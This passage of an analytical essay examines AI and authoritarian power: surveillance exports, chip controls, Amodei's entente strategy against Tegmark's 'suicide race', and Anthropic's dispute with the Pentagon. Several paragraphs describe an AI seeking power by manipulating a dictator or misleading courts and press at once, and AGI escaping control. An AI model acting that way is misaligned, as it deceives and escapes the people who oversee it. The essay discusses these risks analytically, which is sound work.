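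*Algorithmic A-Legality* argued that losing their jobs to AI can also give citizens a reason to rebel. Harari argues that they would have less leverage just when they had more to be angry about. Their success would depend largely on the government's enforcers, since a crowd with no economic power can still overthrow a government if soldiers refuse to shoot at it. Automating both workers and soldiers would therefore be much more dangerous than automating either group alone. Neither group is close to fully automated yet, and this remains a forecast about powerful AI.

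### The people behind the machine

A ruler who replaces enforcers with AI still needs engineers to run it. Gunitsky and Schneier call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the Roman guards who protected emperors and sometimes replaced them. The ruler cannot judge their technical work, so they could delay a warning, change which threats the system flags or make a camera network fail. During an attempted coup, engineers who had made a deal with the challenger could keep the ruler from seeing what was happening without using force.

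Governments already treat such people as hard to replace. When technology workers began to leave Russia in 2022, the Kremlin offered them deferments from conscription and subsidized mortgages, and later exempted them from mobilization.

Many autocracies also have to rent their AI from abroad. Gunitsky reports that a US export-control order in June 2026 barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, and that the company shut the models off for everyone until the government lifted the controls on June 30. A ruler whose police depended on a foreign model could lose access in the same way. But a government that can download a good enough model and run it on its own computers doesn't need the developer's permission to keep using it.

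A few engineers are still much easier for a ruler to control than an army. The ruler can pay a small group well, watch them closely and set them against each other. An army has too many soldiers to buy off easily, and many of them have families among the protesters. The engineers might therefore replace one dictator with another without helping the population. And if AI learns to maintain itself, as one prominent researcher told Gunitsky it soon would, the ruler may not need the engineers for long.

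A ruler who relied on AI instead of people for surveillance would become dependent on the AI. In *Nexus* (2024), Yuval Noah Harari argued that dictatorships are especially vulnerable to this. He compared such a ruler to the Roman emperor Tiberius, who withdrew to Capri and let Sejanus, the commander of the Praetorian Guard, control the information that reached him. An AI seeking power in a dictatorship would have to manipulate only one suspicious person, while in a democracy it would also have to deal with courts, a legislature, local governments and a free press. A dictator could set up an institution to supervise the AI, but that institution might then limit the dictator too.

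In 2018, Harari assumed that AI would obey its owners. He no longer does, which fits Amodei's warning that AI systems are unpredictable and difficult to control. Still, a divided government is safer only if its parts remain independent. If judges, legislators and journalists all relied on the same AI for advice, it could mislead them all at once.

The argument gives dictators a reason to be careful with AI, but people living under a dictator who had become an AI's puppet still couldn't vote out whoever was in charge. The regime could be just as repressive and even harder to remove.

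### Surveillance for sale

China's surveillance works partly because of the people behind it. Neighborhood committees, party officials and community police watched everyday life long before facial recognition, and Beijing added digital tools to a system it had built over decades. Most governments have nothing comparable. Carrozza and colleagues, writing for the Peace Research Institute Oslo, conclude that AI therefore does more for states sliding toward autocracy than for well-established autocracies.

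Governments can now buy much of the technology ready-made. China sells surveillance equipment abroad, often as a "safe city" package. The buyers include Myanmar's military junta, but Carrozza and colleagues also report interest from the more democratic governments of Sri Lanka, the Philippines and Indonesia. In *How Authoritarian States Are Building an International Market for Digital Surveillance*, Dergacheva (2026) sees AI's ability to suppress any protest as its main danger under authoritarian rule.

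Countries can also build such systems themselves. The Human Rights Foundation, which describes India as a "hybrid authoritarian" regime, reports plans for a hackathon to connect 80,000 police cameras in the state of Gujarat. AI tools would scan live video, match faces against watchlists and alert the police. The foundation also says Indian officials have used facial recognition to track student protesters.

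Lian's objection also applies to these purchases, since buying a camera network doesn't give a government loyal police. But a government only beginning to slide toward autocracy needs much less force than Iran used. It can do a lot of damage by finding the organizers of a protest or a journalist's sources and then using ordinary police and tax inspectors against them. Each order may look routine, so the people carrying it out have less reason to refuse. Carrozza and colleagues' conclusion is therefore plausible, although they support it mainly with examples and do not compare countries that bought these systems with similar ones that didn't.

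The systems can also outlast the governments that buy them. Once officials have connected facial recognition to a national identity database, the system is politically and practically difficult to remove. A government that loses an election may leave it to a successor who is more willing to use it.

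## The plan for a democratic coalition to lead in AI

Amodei's main answer to AI-powered repression is for democracies to build powerful AI first. Max Tegmark, who leads an AI safety research group at MIT, quotes the steps of this entente strategy at length in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) and then attacks them.

In Amodei's plan, a coalition of democracies first secures its supply chain, above all the chips that train and run AI. It then builds larger AI systems quickly while blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and chip-making equipment. The resulting AI gives the coalition military superiority, which Amodei calls the "stick". The "carrot" is a share of AI's benefits for countries that support the coalition's efforts to promote democracy. Amodei compares this offer to Atoms for Peace, a 1950s American program that shared civilian nuclear technology.

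As more countries join, the worst adversaries would become isolated. Eventually they would do better to give up competing with democracies and accept the same bargain. Amodei calls the best outcome an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed, when it was easy to believe that liberal democracy had won for good.

The essay announced a forthcoming paper on the entente strategy from RAND, an American research organization. RAND doesn't seem to have published one under that name, but it has published other advice on the same problem. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) describes six possible strategies and recommends steps that make sense whichever one the country chooses. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States concentrate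 on avoiding disaster on the way to advanced AI, and says explicitly that this is not a plan for winning the race.

### Can democracies hold the lead?

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei says refusing to sell chips, chip-making tools and datacenters to the Chinese Communist Party may be the single most important step. China is several years behind the United States in mass-producing the best chips, and he expects the critical period for building powerful AI to fall within those years.

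Supporters of selling chips to China argue that America wins if the world runs on American technology. Amodei compares this to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the missile casings. He also doesn't think sales would make China dependent on American chips, because China is determined to build its own industry no matter what it can buy. For the same reason, he thinks export controls can delay China by a few years at most.

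The lead in models is much shorter. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In October, the research group Epoch AI put open-weight models six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Neither figure covers models that companies keep for internal use, so the real gap could be quite different.

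How much these figures count against chip controls depends partly on how China narrowed the gap. One method is distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In November 2026, Reuters reported that an unnamed US official called distillation the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, Chinese companies are keeping close by relying on American models and might fall back if they lost access to them. If distillation is only one factor among several, Chinese developers can do more with limited chips than supporters of the controls hoped.

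Countries with similar models can still differ greatly in how many chips they have to run them. If a Chinese company matched the best American model but had a tenth of the computing power to run it, China would have a "country of geniuses" with a tenth of the population. It could test fewer drone designs and search fewer computer systems for weaknesses. That would be a serious disadvantage in a conflict with the United States, but it would matter less to a ruler who only needs to outmatch unarmed citizens. Chip controls may therefore protect other countries from China better than they protect people in China from their government.

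Amodei also worries that a small lead could grow, because each generation of AI can help build the next. A three-month lead might then become decisive. But the same feedback makes a narrow lead dangerous to rely on, since one bad quarter could put the other side ahead.

The coalition may be hard to hold together. *The Transatlantic Artificial Intelligence Calculus* (Giambertoni, 2026) describes European doubts about depending on American AI as a legitimate response to an unequal relationship. A Brookings proposal advises middle powers, meaning countries that have some influence but are not superpowers, to pool their resources so that "dependence does not lead to subordination". The US export order of June 2026, which led Anthropic to shut off its two best models for everyone, showed how easily the US government can interrupt the supply. Countries that joined Atoms for Peace could receive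 the reactor itself, but a country that rents AI from an American datacenter has only a connection to it, so the offer of access can quickly become a means of pressure.

### A race that both sides could lose

Tegmark's objection would hold even if the coalition kept its lead. He distinguishes an ordinary arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", in which both sides lose if either one finishes. He considers the AI race a suicide race because he thinks people are closer to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) than to controlling it. AGI here means AI that can do essentially all mental work at least as well as people.

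If the United States races, Tegmark expects China to race too, and both to neglect safety. He thinks most work on making language models safe trains them not to say bad things, which may leave their goals unchanged. A coalition that built AGI this way would not gain military superiority, because it would not control the AGI. Tegmark predicts an "eternal 1984" with a non-human Big Brother, rather than Amodei's "eternal 1991".

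Tegmark proposes building "tool AI", which people can control and which helps with specific goals, such as developing medicines or driving cars. Each country would set safety standards, as it already does for drugs and aircraft. AGI would have to wait until its developers could give a numerical guarantee of safety. He bases this requirement on the standard for jet engines, whose failure rate must be below 0.0001 percent per hour. He thinks the United States and China would both adopt such standards out of self-interest, then press other countries to do the same.

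Amodei replies that a country can defend itself against powerful AI only with comparably powerful AI. Without it, a country could not match its enemy's drones in number or quality, and its cyberdefenses would fail against smarter attacks. He doesn't trust nuclear weapons to compensate for lacking it. Powerful AI might find nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. An enemy might also take control through surveillance and propaganda, leaving the country no obvious moment to threaten a nuclear strike.

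Tegmark could answer that a rival gains nothing from AGI it can't control. Harari's argument that dictators are especially vulnerable to manipulation by their own AI gives Beijing a further reason to be careful. But a government only has to believe it can control AGI to take the risk. Tegmark's comparison with drugs is also weaker than it looks, because a country that approves a dangerous drug mainly harms its own patients, while uncontrolled AGI would endanger even countries with excellent standards.

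*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that gives less priority to safety. In the model, exactly one of them develops AGI.

Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. Developing AGI first is worth 10 and coming second is worth 4. If both countries choose the same strategy, each has an even chance of coming first, which is worth 7 on average. If only one accelerates, it always comes first. AGI built in haste costs both countries an amount *c*, whichever of them builds it. One country's expected results are then:

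| | The other country is careful | The other country accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **It is careful** | 7 | 4 − *c* |
| **It accelerates** | 10 − *c* | 7 − *c* |

If the other country accelerates, accelerating is always better by 3, because the country suffers *c* either way. If the other is careful, accelerating is better only when *c* is less than 3. So when *c* is less than 3, both countries race and get 7 − *c*, though both would have got 7 by being careful. When *c* is more than 3, each does best to be careful as long as it trusts the other to be careful too. Abraham and colleagues similarly find that if the perceived risks are larger than the advantage of coming first, countries may still race, but an agreement not to race becomes more stable. They think such agreements need common knowledge of the danger, so that each side knows the other sees it.

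The threshold of 3 is half the difference between coming first and coming second. Amodei would say this difference is far too small, because coming second to an autocracy could mean conquest or permanent tyranny. If coming second is worth −20, the threshold rises to 15. Tegmark would say that *c* is the loss of everything, which exceeds any threshold. Abraham and colleagues assume that the country in second place still gains from AGI, so their model leaves out the outcome Amodei fears most.

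A commenter on Tegmark's essay thought the dispute depended on whether loss of control is a greater danger than "eternal authoritarianism". The commenter put Amodei's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 to 25 percent, and guessed that Amodei would put the chance of permanent authoritarianism at 50 to 75 percent if nobody acted to prevent it.

Even if that guess is right, the decision depends on how much racing changes each risk. If racing made lasting tyranny 30 percentage points less likely and loss of control 10 points more likely, it would make sense to someone who thinks the two outcomes are equally bad. It would not make sense to someone who thinks loss of control is more than three times as bad, perhaps because a tyranny might end and extinction can't be undone. Nobody has good estimates of these numbers, and Tegmark thinks racing raises the risk of losing control by far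 more than 10 points.

Amodei tries to reduce both risks at once by using chip controls to slow autocracies down for a few years, so that democracies can give up some of their lead to build AI more carefully. This is a sensible compromise if the lead lasts for years, but a single extra round of safety testing could use up most of a three-month lead.

### Autocratic or aggressive?

Tegmark assumes that China would respond to an American race by racing too. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, in Current Affairs, explains this with the "security dilemma": one country arms to protect itself, its rival sees a threat and arms too, and both end up less safe. The article says the word "entente" recalls the alliances before the First World War, which turned a local conflict into a general one.

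Amodei's 2026 essay gives Beijing some grounds for alarm. He wants democracies to use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". He also considers the view that people can no longer accept autocracy once powerful AI exists. A Chinese leader who read this would have little reason to accept being second in AI.

The Current Affairs article also objects that autocracy is an internal characteristic, and that other countries should worry about whether a country is aggressive. By that standard, the writer considers the United States more dangerous than China, citing its wars since 2001, its seizure of Venezuela's president and its threats to take Greenland.

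The distinction matters because military superiority would let a democracy with an aggressive government do great harm abroad. But the article gives too little weight to Amodei's fears. He thinks Chinese citizens are the most likely victims of Chinese AI, and their suffering would matter even if China never attacked anyone. The article also doesn't mention Taiwan, which Amodei lists among the democracies already under cyberattack. A country's past behavior is also an uncertain guide to what it would do with an army no other country could defeat.

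### Democracies that turn AI on their own citizens

Amodei thinks democracies might misuse AI, and he puts those that are competitive in it second on his list of actors to worry about. Democracies normally have safeguards against using the army or the intelligence services on their own people. In the United States these include the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches, and the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of the military in law enforcement. Because AI tools need so few people to operate them, a government might use them to get around these safeguards. Amodei says that some democracies are already letting the safeguards erode.

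Undemocratic countries with large datacenters are third on the list, because their governments could seize the machines. AI companies are fourth, which Amodei finds "somewhat awkward" to say because he runs one. Companies lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state, but they control the best models and could use them to manipulate millions of customers. He doubts that ordinary corporate governance can handle this risk, because it exists to protect shareholders.

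Amodei proposes that democracies may use AI to defend themselves in any way that would not make them "more like our autocratic adversaries". He considers domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda completely illegitimate. Fully autonomous weapons and AI advice on strategy are harder cases, because democracies may need them for defense. He wants both used with great caution and under strong oversight, perhaps by branches of government other than the executive.

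The rule works well for extreme cases, such as a system that ranks citizens by loyalty. It works less well for problems such as pooled data and weak oversight, which Sania, Ziosi and Barez found under both kinds of government in *From Democracies to Autocracies*. A democracy with these problems already resembles an autocracy in those respects, so a rule against becoming more like one comes too late to prevent them. The rule also covers only national defense. A tax office and a police force could each have a good reason to collect records, and a later government could combine those records without calling the result surveillance.

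Existing US law may not prevent mass surveillance with AI. Amodei thinks the government could probably record all conversations in public places without violating the Constitution. Sorting through so many recordings used to be impractical, but AI could transcribe them and build a picture of most citizens' attitudes and loyalties. He would support new civil liberties laws, or even a constitutional amendment, to stop such uses of AI.

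### The dispute with the Pentagon

The gap between lawful and safe uses of AI soon became a practical problem for Anthropic. The company had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its technology for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted access to the models for all lawful purposes.

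The negotiations failed. In February 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security, and the government designated the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic challenged this in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal powers. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that in August a federal judge in California found one of the designations to be "unlawful retaliation".

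On September 25, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defense work. The majority reasoned that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop it from doing authorized work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic said it "respectfully disagrees" and was considering a further appeal.

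Anthropic's demand on surveillance follows from Amodei's rule. "All lawful purposes" could include the mass recording he describes, so a promise to obey the law would not have ruled it out. On autonomous weapons, the company asked for a firmer limit than Amodei does in the essay, where he accepts that democracies might need them.

The Pentagon also has a serious argument. Voters can remove a president but not the head of a company, and an army can't easily depend on a supplier that might restrict its weapons during a war. Amodei himself ranks AI companies among the dangers and wants AI to remain subject to democratic processes. But the executive branch is only one part of a democracy, and it is the part that would do the spying. Both court cases concerned the government's treatment of Anthropic, so neither settles how far the government may use AI to watch its citizens. Only legislation could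 set a limit for every supplier, and until it does, the Pentagon can buy from a company that asks for fewer assurances.

The dispute also bears on the complaint that Amodei profits from the race he recommends. Current Affairs points out that an AI arms race would be very profitable for his company, and Tegmark notes that industries from tobacco to oil have found creative arguments against regulation. Anthropic's refusal to accept the Pentagon's terms is some evidence that profit isn't its only motive, though the contract was small for a company that investors valued at more than $1.5 trillion in November 2026. Amodei's support for chip controls is weaker evidence, because the controls cost chipmakers sales but help Anthropic by holding back its Chinese competitors. His commercial interest is a good reason to compare his claims about China's chips and the danger of coming second with those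 of people who have no commercial stake.
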